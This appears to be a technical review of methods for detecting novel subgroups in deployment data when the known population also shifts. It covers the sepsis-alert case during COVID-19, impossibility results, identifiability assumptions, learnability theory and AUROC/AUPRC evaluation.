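# Detecting novel subgroups when the known population also shifts: methods, error bounds and assumptions

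## A new group arrives while the known population changes

Novelty detection means finding cases in new data of a kind that earlier data did not contain. Engineers use it to monitor deployed machine-learning models, because a model can be badly wrong about a kind of patient, image or document that its training data lacked, and its outputs may still look normal. Most methods look for differences between the new data and the old. This is much harder when the familiar cases have also changed, because a difference may then come from that change or from a new kind of case.

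In the spring of 2020, a Michigan hospital faced both changes at once. It was using the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program from Epic Systems that scores each patient from 0 to 100. The score represents the percent chance of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, within six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the hospital set the alert threshold at 6, and nurses reported that the number of alerts felt untenable. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that switched the tool off, attributed the problem to a change in the patient population that had altered the relationship between fever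 and bacterial sepsis.

The same thing happened elsewhere. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the program's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. Part of this increase arose because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the patients who left would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%, with daily alerts still at 953. The other 410 daily alerts must reflect COVID-19 patients, or ordinary patients in worse condition than before, or both. Alert counts can't separate these, and Wong and colleagues did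 not measure how many alerts were correct.

As Wald and Saria (2023) point out in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, the hospital could not have excluded COVID-19 patients from the tool, because staff did not have the diagnoses when patients arrived. Anyone trying to find the new group had to rely on the measurements alone, while the rest of the hospital's population was also changing.

### The mixture and the two rates

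Call the records from before or during training the source data, with distribution $P_S$. They contain only known groups. The target data are the unlabelled records from deployment, with distribution $P_T$:

$$P_T = (1-\alpha)P_K + \alpha P_N$$

Here $P_K$ is the distribution of target cases from known groups, $P_N$ is the distribution of the novel subgroup, and $\alpha$, the novel share, is the fraction of target data that comes from the novel subgroup. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied this mixture assuming that the distribution of known cases doesn't change, so $P_K = P_S$. Wald and Saria dropped that assumption. Any difference between $P_S$ and $P_K$ is called a background shift, a term from *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025). It includes changes in how common the known groups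 are and in what their members look like. In the hospital example, the pandemic patients are the novel subgroup and the cancelled surgeries cause a background shift.

A detector $h$ takes one record and either flags it as novel or doesn't. Two of its properties are easy to estimate by counting:

- the source false-alarm rate $\beta(h)$, the fraction of source data that it flags. Every one of these flags is a mistake, since the source contains nothing novel.
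- the target flag rate $a(h)$, the fraction of target data that it flags.

Both papers by Wald and Saria's group call the target flag rate "recall", because they treat every target record as a positive when they compute it. It is not the share of novel cases that the detector catches. A perfect detector catches all of them and still has a target flag rate of only $\alpha$. Writing $P_K(h)$ and $P_N(h)$ for the fractions of known and novel target cases that $h$ flags, the mixture gives

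$$a(h) = (1-\alpha)P_K(h) + \alpha P_N(h).$$

The quantities on the right can't be measured directly because the target data have no labels. This matters less without background shift, because $P_K(h)$ then equals $\beta(h)$, which can be estimated from the source data, and any flags beyond $(1-\alpha)\beta(h)$ must fall on novel cases. With background shift, $P_K(h)$ can differ from $\beta(h)$, so the extra flags may fall on known cases. Telling the two apart requires assumptions about how far the known population can have shifted.

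The literature speaks of novel classes, categories and subgroups, and Wald and Saria use the words interchangeably. Nothing in the mixture depends on the choice. A new tumour type that needs its own label and a new sort of patient under an existing label both enter as a distribution $P_N$ that the source lacks. The known side works the same way. Wald and Saria describe it as a set of hidden subpopulations $G_1, \dots, G_m$, which the source mixes in proportions $\gamma_i$ and the known part of the target mixes in other proportions $\hat\gamma_i$:

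$$P_S = \sum_i \gamma_i G_i, \qquad P_K = \sum_i \hat\gamma_i G_i.$$

The detector's designer need not know which record belongs to which $G_i$, or even how many groups there are. In one of the tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, the source photographs are labeled by broad kind of indoor scene, such as shopping places and workplaces, but not by the subtypes whose proportions change. A group counts as new only if the source did not contain it at all. If it was rare in the source and is now common, its growth is part of the background shift.

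### A running example

Suppose the source data are 80% group A and 20% group B. The target data contain 10,000 records, of which 5% belong to a novel group. The remaining known cases are 30% A and 70% B. Neither dataset has group labels.

| Group | Source data | Known part of the target | All target data | Target records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 28.5% | 2,850 |
| B | 20% | 70% | 66.5% | 6,650 |
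| Novel | 0% | 0% | 5% | 500 |

With the source's proportions, 10,000 records would have included 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B. The target has 5,150 fewer A records, 4,650 more B records and 500 novel ones. So about 90% of the surplus comes from B, which was already present in the source.

This is enough to mislead a method that looks for the biggest difference between the two datasets. A detector that flags exactly the B records has a source false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a target flag rate of 0.665, a gap of 46.5 percentage points, but it finds no novel cases. A detector that flags exactly the novel group has rates of 0 and 0.05, a gap of only 5 points, so the method would choose the first detector. However, only the second detector never flags source data, and much of the later work on this problem builds on that property.

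### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A statistical test can compare the two datasets as wholes to determine whether anything has changed. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) apply such tests to images from before and after a medical device goes on the market, to find out whether the mix of patients or scanners has changed. In the running example, the test should detect a change even without the 500 novel records, because the known population has also shifted, so a positive result is not evidence of a new group.

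Out-of-distribution detectors test whether a single record is novel by scoring how unusual it is compared with the source data. One source record in five comes from B, so belonging to B does not in itself make a record unusual. Koch and colleagues point out that when only the proportions of known subgroups change, no individual image is atypical, and case-by-case detection is the wrong tool for noticing the change. Background shift can still raise such a detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of source data and all of those mistakes fall in B, which means it flags 5% of B. B makes up 70% of the known target cases, so the detector flags 3.5% of those cases. Its false-alarm rate more than triples, although it treats every record exactly as before.

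*Which cases form a new group?* The answer is a set of records, ideally the 500, and the evidence can come from many cases together. The detector may therefore learn from the unlabelled target data as well as the source data. Blanchard and colleagues explain that a single novel case in a region full of normal ones looks normal, but many novel cases there make the region more crowded than the source data would predict. A detector built from source data alone cannot measure this crowding, so it relies on an assumption about where novelties will lie. Blanchard and colleagues show that the standard method, which flags regions where source data are sparse, is optimal only if novelties are spread evenly over the range of the normal data.

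Using the target data in this way is legitimate because the detector isn't told which records are novel. Wald and Saria consider it reasonable wherever a detector can adapt to newly observed data, and it lets them prove guarantees that are often impossible for detectors that use only source data. However, it delays detection, because enough of the new group has to arrive before its members can stand out together. Crowding also stops being proof of novelty once the background shifts. In the running example, the region of B is the most crowded in the data, with 6,650 records compared with the 2,000 expected from the source.

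### Scoring a detector when the new group is rare

To test a detector, researchers take data whose groups they know, remove one group from the source, and leave it in the target as the novel group. Most detectors score each record and apply a threshold to the score to flag records. Wald and Saria compare methods without fixing a threshold. Choosing a sensible threshold for the older methods requires an estimate of $\alpha$, and most ways of estimating $\alpha$ assume that the known population has not shifted.

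At any one threshold, a detector's recall, in the usual sense, is the share of novel cases it flags, its false positive rate is the share of known target cases it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are novel. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores above a randomly chosen known one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under it, AUPRC, is in effect the average of the precision at each novel case, going down the list from highest score to lowest.

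A detector ranks six records from highest score to lowest: novel, known, novel, known, known, known. The novel record ranks higher in seven of the eight pairs of one novel and one known record, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first novel record and 2/3 at the second, and averaging the two gives an AUPRC of about 0.83. If each known record is replaced by ten with the same score, the AUROC is still 0.875, because 70 of 80 pairs are in the right order. But the second novel record drops to twelfth place, where precision is 2/12, and the AUPRC falls to about 0.58. A person working down the list now finds ten false alarms before the second novel record, instead of one.

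McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the relation between the two scores in a pair of formulas. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn novel case, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $F(t)$ the fraction of all target records that score above $t$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

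AUPRC differs from AUROC in dividing by $F(t)$. Because $F(t)$ is small near the top of the list, a false alarm there lowers AUPRC a lot, whereas a misordered pair lowers AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list.

This makes a large difference in the running example. Suppose a detector ranks 475 known records first, then all 500 novel ones, then the remaining known records. Only 5% of the known records outrank the novel group, so the AUROC is 0.95, which sounds excellent. But the AUPRC is about 0.32, and a doctor who starts at the top will read 475 known records before reaching a novel one.

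Random ranking always gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, but Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) note in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that its AUPRC equals the share of positives, which is 0.05 here. An AUPRC of 0.32 is therefore more than six times the chance level, though the ranking is still a poor guide to which cases to read. Raw AUPRC values from different experiments are hard to compare because the chance level changes with the novel share. That share was between 0.005 and 0.06 in Wald and Saria's tests, and averaged about 0.07 on two of Chaudhari and colleagues' datasets and 0.16 on a third, a range of about thirtyfold.

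McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare classes, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim is wrong and recommend choosing between the scores by which mistakes would do more harm. AUPRC suits a hospital that can investigate only a few flagged records and wants those to be right. If missing a carrier of a new infection is the greater danger, they recommend AUROC, because the novel cases that the detector ranks low then matter most, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC mainly rewards improvement in whichever subpopulation has more positives. A hospital that chose its detector by AUPRC could therefore get one that works well on wards where the new disease is common and poorly on wards where it has only begun to appear.

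## Which assumptions make detection possible

A detector can make two kinds of mistake on the target data. It can flag a known case or fail to flag a novel one. Its error is the fraction of target records on which it does either:

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)P_K(h) + \alpha\,(1-P_N(h)).$$

A hospital can't compute a detector's error without labels on the target records, so any guarantee about the error needs an assumption that relates the known part of the target data to the source data. Wald and Saria prove that without such an assumption, no method can guarantee an expected error below 0.5, the error of a coin toss, even when a perfect detector exists.

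### Two problems with identical data

Let half of the target data come from a distribution $Q$ and half from a distribution $D$. Suppose that some detector $h^*$ flags everything from $D$ and nothing from $Q$. The source distribution $P_S$ can be anything. Two different situations would produce these data:

- Problem 1: the cases from $Q$ are known, and those from $D$ are novel.
- Problem 2: the cases from $D$ are known, and those from $Q$ are novel.

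The target distribution is $\tfrac12 Q + \tfrac12 D$ in both problems, and the source distribution is also the same. So any method will produce the same detectors with the same probabilities in both. But every record that is novel in Problem 1 is known in Problem 2, and the other way round. The errors of a detector $h$ in the two problems are

$$R_1(h) = \tfrac12 Q(h) + \tfrac12\,(1-D(h)), \qquad R_2(h) = \tfrac12 D(h) + \tfrac12\,(1-Q(h)),$$

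and they add up to 1. A detector with error $\varepsilon$ in Problem 1 has error $1-\varepsilon$ in Problem 2. A method's expected errors, averaged over the random samples, also add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

A label on a target record would help distinguish the two problems. If a doctor examined one patient from $D$ and found a new disease, that would rule out Problem 2. More unlabelled data would not help. With infinitely many records the hospital would know $P_S$ and $P_T$ exactly, and both problems would still fit those distributions. Labels on the source data would not help either, since the two problems share the same source.

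The equal split simplifies the proof but isn't necessary. If the novel share is $\alpha$ in Problem 1 and $1-\alpha$ in Problem 2, the target distributions still match and the errors still add up to 1. If $\alpha$ is known to be 5%, a detector can achieve a low error by flagging nothing, since it is then wrong about only 5% of the records. But knowing $\alpha$ doesn't help find the group, because any slice that holds 5% of the target could be the novel one, and the data would look the same in each case.

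### Irreducibility, when the known population stays fixed

If there is no background shift, $P_K = P_S$, and the swap is impossible because the source data show what the known cases look like. One ambiguity remains. Suppose 40% of the novel group looks exactly like a random draw from the source, so that $P_N = 0.4P_S + 0.6Q$. With a novel share of 5%, the target is

$$0.95P_S + 0.05\,(0.4P_S + 0.6Q) = 0.97P_S + 0.03Q,$$

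which is also what a novel share of 3% would produce if the novel distribution were $Q$. The condition that excludes this is called irreducibility. It requires that the largest $\gamma$ for which $P_N$ can take the form $\gamma P_S + (1-\gamma)Q$, with any distribution $Q$, is zero. In plain terms, no fraction of the novel group may look like a random sample of the source.

Under irreducibility, some kinds of source case hardly ever occur in the novel group, or never do. The arrival of the novel group dilutes those cases by a factor of $1-\alpha$ and every other kind by less, so the strongest dilution reveals the novel share:

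$$1-\alpha = \inf_B \frac{P_T(B)}{P_S(B)},$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of inputs that occur in the source. For example, the condition holds for a new infection that never affects newborns. If newborns made up 10% of the source and make up 9.5% of the target, the novel share is 5%. It fails if the infection strikes a cross-section of all patients and leaves no trace in the measurements of some of them.

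Blanchard and colleagues had already proved that learning without background shift requires irreducibility. Wald and Saria note that their own impossibility result doesn't follow from that proof. The swap argument applies even when a perfect detector exists. No such detector exists when irreducibility fails, because part of the novel group is then mixed into the known cases.

Background shift makes the dilution formula badly wrong. In the running example, group A falls from 80% of the source to 28.5% of the target, a ratio of about 0.36, so the formula gives a novel share of 64% instead of 5%. Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift*, describe the problem in terms of probability. When the known population is fixed, every known case is equally likely to be in the source. In the running example the chances are unequal. If we pool equal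 numbers of source records and known target records, a record from A has a 73% chance of being a source record, and a record from B has a 22% chance.

### Strong positivity, when only the proportions of labelled classes change

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allow the known population to change in one way. The source data carry class labels, the proportions of the known classes may change freely, and a new class may appear, but each known class must look the same inside as before:

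$$P_S(x \mid y=j) = P_T(x \mid y=j) \quad \text{for every known class } j.$$

This alone doesn't determine how many target records are novel. Garg and colleagues show that adding a condition they call strong positivity is enough. It requires a set of inputs where the novel class never occurs and where the matrix of probabilities $P_S(x \mid y)$, with a row for each input and a column for each known class, is diagonal and has full rank. This means each known class has some input that no other class, known or novel, produces.

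Suppose that the source records in the running example have group labels, that 10% of A records carry a marker found in no other group, and that 10% of B records carry a different such marker. In the target, 2.85% of records carry A's marker and 6.65% carry B's. Because the distribution of records within each group hasn't changed, A must make up 28.5% of the target and B 66.5%, which leaves 5% for the novel group. The markers don't have to be known in advance, because for each known group $j$, the ratio $P_T(x)/P_S(x \mid y=j)$ is lowest at inputs found only in that group, where it equals the group's share of the target. Subtracting each known group's contribution from the target then gives the distribution of the novel group.

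Strong positivity holds if each known disease has a laboratory test that is positive for that disease alone. It fails if one known disease is a mild form of another and every set of measurements the mild form produces can also come from the severe form. Garg and colleagues consider a looser condition, weak positivity, under which the matrix must have linearly independent columns but need not be diagonal. They prove that detection under label shift requires weak positivity, but that weak positivity isn't sufficient, because two different sets of inputs can both meet the condition and imply different class proportions.

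The label-shift assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. Wald and Saria point out that someone must define every patient subgroup that could change in size and label its members. Suppose a hospital labels all its surgical patients as one class, then cancels planned operations but not emergencies. The assumption fails because emergency patients now make up a larger share of the class, which changes the distribution of features within it.

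### A four-state counterexample

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that strong positivity stops being sufficient once the known classes may also change inside. Their example has two known classes and only four possible inputs, or states. It depends on a small number $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 here:

| State | Class 1 in the source | Class 2 in the source | All source data | All target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
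| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.5 |

States 1 and 2 satisfy strong positivity because no novel case falls in either, and each contains members of only one known class: class 1 in state 1 and class 2 in state 2. Under label shift, this would be enough to determine how much of the target is novel. If class 1 were present in the target, 90% of its members would be in state 1. The target has no records there, so class 1 would be absent. Class 2 would be absent for the same reason, so the whole target would be novel.

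Without the label shift assumption, the empty states show only that the known cases have moved. The known cases may all be in state 3, with the novel records in state 4, or the reverse. Both situations produce the same source and target data, so the swap argument applies again. Any detector's errors in the two situations add up to 1, so no method can guarantee an expected error below 0.5.

The example also shows that a working assumption must require the novel group to be absent from the source region. Chaudhari and colleagues' written assumption requires only that a perfect detector exists and that the known cases occupy a state that also occurs in the source. Both situations meet these requirements, so their own counterexample satisfies the assumption. However, states 3 and 4 both occur in the source, so a novel group in either state sits where source cases also fall.

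### Invariance of order

Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning, where the examples come from one class and from an unlabelled mixture of two, have also tried an assumption about ranking. Wald and Saria summarize it roughly as

$$P_S(x) > P_T(x) \;\Rightarrow\; P_K(x) > P_N(x).$$

Any input that is more common in the source than in the target must also be more common among the known target cases than in the novel group. This condition holds in the running example, where only A is more common in the source and no novel case lies in A.

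This assumption can fail when a familiar kind of patient becomes scarce and some novel patients look the same. Suppose patients recovering from surgery make up 10% of the source but only 1% of the known target cases, and 30% of the novel group resembles them. If the novel group is 5% of the target, patients with this appearance make up about 2.5% of the target. That is less than their 10% share of the source, so the assumption requires them to be less common in the novel group than among the known target cases, but they are thirty times as common.

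Wald and Saria object that the assumption treats the source and the known target cases differently. They argue that a new disease should be detectable whichever of two hospitals it reaches. Exchanging the two known populations in the surgery example makes recovering patients 1% of the source and 10% of the known target cases. They now make up 11% of the target, more than in the source, so the assumption no longer applies to them. The assumption therefore holds after the exchange but not before it, even though the disease and the two populations are the same.

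### Support overlap and separability

The assumption behind most of the later methods places no limit on the size of a change. The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of inputs that it can produce. Support overlap requires that

$$\text{Supp}(P_K) \subseteq \text{Supp}(P_S),$$

so known cases in the target fall only where source cases could also have fallen. Separability requires a detector $h^*$ that flags every novel case and never flags a known one, in the source or in the target:

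$$P_S(h^*) = 0, \qquad P_K(h^*) = 0, \qquad P_N(h^*) = 1.$$

Together, the two conditions rule out the swap. Known cases must lie inside the source's support and novel cases outside it, so the same target records cannot be known in one problem and novel in another.

Wald and Saria show that the novel share then follows from $P_S$ and $P_T$. Look for the smallest $\gamma$ that lets one write

$$P_T = (1-\gamma)P + \gamma Q,$$

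where $P$ stays within the source's support and $Q$ is any distribution. The true decomposition has $\gamma = \alpha$. It puts exactly $1-\alpha$ of the target inside the region that $h^*$ leaves unflagged. A smaller $\gamma$ would put at least $1-\gamma$ there, which is too much, so the minimum is $\alpha$.

The running example satisfies both conditions if the novel records look unlike any record from A or B. Group B's growth from 20% to 70% of the known cases doesn't matter, because B was already in the source. The calculation uses only the 5% of target records that fall where the source has no records. Unlike the calculation with telltale inputs, it needs no group labels.

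Garg and colleagues also use separability, as an alternative to strong positivity under label shift. They add the requirement that the known classes' distributions be linearly independent, because they want to estimate the share of each known class as well as the novel one. Linear independence isn't needed if the goal is only to find the novel group.

### The scarcity of unicorns

Exact conditions on support are hard to rely on in practice, because a finite sample doesn't show exactly where source cases could have fallen, and a new group of patients may overlap slightly with old ones. Wald and Saria therefore replace these conditions with the scarcity-of-unicorns assumption, which requires events that are rare in the source to stay rare among known target cases.

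To state it, they define a rare-event divergence. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of detectors that a method can choose from, and let $\beta$ be the highest probability that counts as rare. Then

$$d_\beta(P_S \,\|\, P_K) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{H}:\; P_S(g) \le \beta} 2\,\bigl|P_S(g) - P_K(g)\bigr|.$$

This takes every available detector that flags at most a fraction $\beta$ of the source, finds the largest change in its flag rate from the source to the known target cases, and doubles it. The assumption is that $d_\beta \le \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ for a known $\beta$ and some number $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ below 1. For any detector with a source false-alarm rate of at most $\beta$, it follows that

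$$P_K(h) \le \beta(h) + \tfrac12\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}.$$

Wald and Saria use this inequality to bound a detector's total error.

Support overlap makes $d_\beta$ zero at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 0$, the definition includes only detectors that flag a set with source probability zero. Under support overlap, any such set also has probability zero among known target cases, so every difference in the definition is zero. The proof doesn't use separability.

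In the running example, no known group became more than 3.5 times as common, and the distributions within A and B did not change. A detector that flags a fraction $\beta$ of the source therefore flags at most $3.5\beta$ of the known target cases. The difference is at most $2.5\beta$, so the divergence $d_\beta$ is at most $5\beta$. The detector described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of the source, all of it in B, reaches this limit. At $\beta = 0.01$, the divergence is at most 0.05, and that detector wrongly flags about 330 of the 9,500 known target records. That is a lot compared with the 500 novel records, but far fewer than the 6,650 false alarms from flagging all of B.

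Groups that shrink hardly interfere with detection. If an event has probability at most $\beta$ in the source and disappears from the target, it adds at most $2\beta$ to the divergence. Common groups may shrink or vanish, as long as no rare group becomes common in their place.

Wald and Saria describe the assumption as rather non-restrictive. That seems right for gradual changes in a hospital's mix of patients, but less so for an outbreak of a known but very rare disease. Suppose such a disease accounts for 0.1% of source cases and 10% of known target cases. Support overlap holds, so $d_0 = 0$, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the divergence is at least $2 \times (0.1 - 0.001)$, or about 0.2. A target of 10,000 records would contain 950 patients with this disease, nearly twice as many as the novel group. A source sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case nothing in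 the data distinguishes the disease from a new one. Setting $\beta$ to zero doesn't solve the problem, because Wald and Saria's guarantee for finite samples requires a value above zero even when separability holds. In practice, then, support overlap is not enough. One must also assume that no very small known group has grown many times over, and the monitoring data can't confirm this, because computing $d_\beta$ requires a sample containing only known target cases.

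### Two ways to be wrong

A new scanner can break support overlap. Suppose the hospital replaces one machine, and 10% of the B patients in the running example now produce images unlike any in the source. These 665 patients still belong to the known population, but a detector that flags everything outside the source's support will flag them along with the 500 novel records, for a total of 1,165. The estimated novel share rises from 5% to 11.65%, and precision falls from 100% to 43%. The scarcity-of-unicorns assumption also fails, unless one accepts a large $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$. If some available detector can pick out the new images, it flags none of the source and 7% of the known target cases, so $d_0$ is at least 0.14.

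The hospital could discard the measurements that depend on the scanner. This might restore support overlap, but it could also remove the features that set a new disease apart.

A new disease that looks like an old one violates the separability assumption. If 200 of the 500 novel patients have the same measurements as ordinary B patients, only 300 records lie outside the source's support, and the estimated novel share is 3%. The other 200 look like growth in group B. The rare-event divergence doesn't reflect this failure, because it compares known cases with known cases. More data would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, so the hospital would need a different measurement, such as a test for the new virus.

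A detector can also create this problem by reducing each record to a single anomaly score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that such scores cannot reveal every change in the distribution. Unless almost every score corresponds to only one possible input, several distributions that differ from the original and from each other produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A new group that is plainly visible in the full records could therefore be undetectable from their scores.

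When researchers know the true groups, they can test separability by training an "oracle" classifier with labels for the supposedly novel class and measuring how well it performs. Chaudhari and colleagues regard scores above 0.98 on both AUROC and AUPRC as ideal. Their oracle fell short of this on the novel classes in their product-review data, but their detector still outperformed the alternatives there. Wald and Saria found that an oracle was nearly perfect at identifying held-out types of mouse cell. It was less accurate on held-out diagnoses in intensive-care records, probably because doctors make those diagnoses using information that the dataset lacks.

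These results suggest that detection can still work when its assumptions are modestly violated. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, where the oracle test can't be run because nobody has labels for the new group. A hospital can hold out diseases it already knows, but that doesn't show how distinctive the next new disease will be.

### Detectors that see no target data

The theory of out-of-distribution detection studies methods that learn what is normal from the source alone, so changes in the target can't mislead the training. Its results are mostly pessimistic, even though it usually assumes that the known population stays fixed.

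Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a method can succeed without examples of novel cases. They call detection learnable if some method's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the source sample grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of source and novel distributions. If all pairs are permitted, detection isn't learnable with any useful family of detectors, because novel cases can fall in the same places as source cases. The best decision there depends on how common novel cases are, and source data contain no information about that.

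Requiring the two supports to be disjoint doesn't solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work, give three conditions under which detection remains unlearnable:

- for every input, some detector in the family flags it.
- there is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept as normal.
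- the family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns it can fit.

A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but not in detection. When known and novel data have disjoint supports, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The extended version proves similar limits when performance is measured by AUROC.

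The paper also gives a more encouraging result for cases where only finitely many source distributions are possible. In these cases, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source distribution, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible both on the known cases and on every novel group that might accompany them. This condition is hard to meet if the novel group could be almost anything.

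Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that disjoint supports are not enough even when the required sample size can depend on the unknown source distribution and the family of detectors is unrestricted. For any finite sample, infinitely many pairs of distributions remain possible, and a detector that guards against every possible novel group must flag many known cases. No method has an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on all such problems. With a novel share of 5%, this bound is 0.0475, only slightly below the 0.05 error from flagging nothing. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect detector exists.

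Target data can make such a problem easy. Suppose that every input is a number between 0 and 1, that source cases are spread evenly over this range, and that all cases in the novel group have the same value. A method that uses only source data cannot identify that value. But if 500 of 10,000 target records belonged to the group, they would all share exactly the same value, and the group would be obvious. More generally, Wald and Saria prove that with target data, support overlap and separability, detection is learnable with any family of detectors that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

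Without target data, detection works only if the source data has a helpful shape, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove guarantees for several such cases. The simplest is when every novel case is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the source's support. A detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of some source record and flag the rest. It will never miss a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer as source records fill in the normal region. If that region also has a known maximum diameter, the hospital can calculate in advance how many records it needs. Similar guarantees hold when the supports are disjoint and either the source or the novel distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. When the source's support is convex and its distribution has a density, a detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the source records, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough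 for every such distribution.

Researchers are still working out which families of detectors can be learned from source data alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which treats the task as learning from positive examples only, disproves a conjecture by Natarajan. Natarajan had found the exact condition for learning when a detector may make only one kind of mistake, and expected the same condition to apply when it may make both.

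Background shift weakens even the positive results. A detector that accepts everything within $\tau$ of a source record will wrongly flag the patients from the new scanner if their images have moved by more than $\tau$. Even when support overlap holds, the detector can raise far more false alarms than one would expect from the source data. This happens when many known target cases now fall in a part of the normal region that contributed few source records, because some of those cases land in the gaps between the records.

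## Detectors that assume the known population stays fixed

Many detectors assume that the known part of the target still has the same distribution as the source, $P_K = P_S$. They differ in how much they use the target data. Anomaly scores don't use it, some methods use it only to choose a threshold, and a domain classifier learns from it which records to flag. Background shift causes a different error in each case.

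### Anomaly scores from source data alone

An anomaly score usually comes from an ordinary classifier that engineers trained to sort source records into known classes. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. For each record $x$, the classifier outputs a probability $p(k \mid x)$ for every known class $k$, and its confidence is the largest of these:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x).$$

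A record with low confidence counts as novel. Other scores use the features $e(x)$, the list of numbers that a neural network computes just before it assigns the probabilities. The Mahalanobis score finds the average features $\mu_k$ of each known class and the spread $\Sigma$ of features around those averages, then measures how far a record lies from the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_k\, (e(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_k).$$

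A record with a large distance counts as novel.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class and distance measures whether the features are unusual, so neither measures novelty. A novel record can look known on both scores. When they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. A known record can also look novel if, for example, it is a photograph of several familiar objects, which lowers the classifier's confidence in any one label. Confidence-type scores separated such photographs from truly new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

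Bigger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained an oracle classifier on the features of known and novel images to find the best result any feature-based score could achieve. Even with the largest network, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of new classes. The distance score did worse than the oracle, largely because it gives weight to features that don't help. Keeping only the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the useful ones depended on the novel images, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

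Modelling the density of the source data directly doesn't solve this either. Deciding whether $x$ is more likely to be novel than known requires the ratio $p_N(x)/p_S(x)$, and the source data contain information only about $p_S(x)$.

This critique shows that the scores can fail, but they are often useful when the known population is stable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that are absent from a standard set of training images but similar to it in style. Averaged over 13 networks, confidence separated them from ordinary images of known classes with an AUROC of 0.80. Yang and colleagues then replaced the ordinary images with altered ones of the same known classes:

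| Known images compared with the new classes | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted photographs (blur, noise and so on) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Sketches | 0.46 | 0.31 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank known images as more novel than the novel ones. A monitor using the distance score would investigate sketches of familiar objects before photographs of new ones. Small changes to an image can also affect its score. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence. But ViM, a score that combines features with the classifier's outputs, rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images before the zoom and only 62% after it.

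Detectors show the same sensitivity in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which treats altered images as the ones to find, whereas *ImageNet-OOD* treats them as known. ViM and two distance scores detected strongly altered images with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87, while most scores reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on slightly altered ones. A detector that does well on this test would raise false alarms in a hospital looking for a new disease, because it would flag altered images of known diseases.

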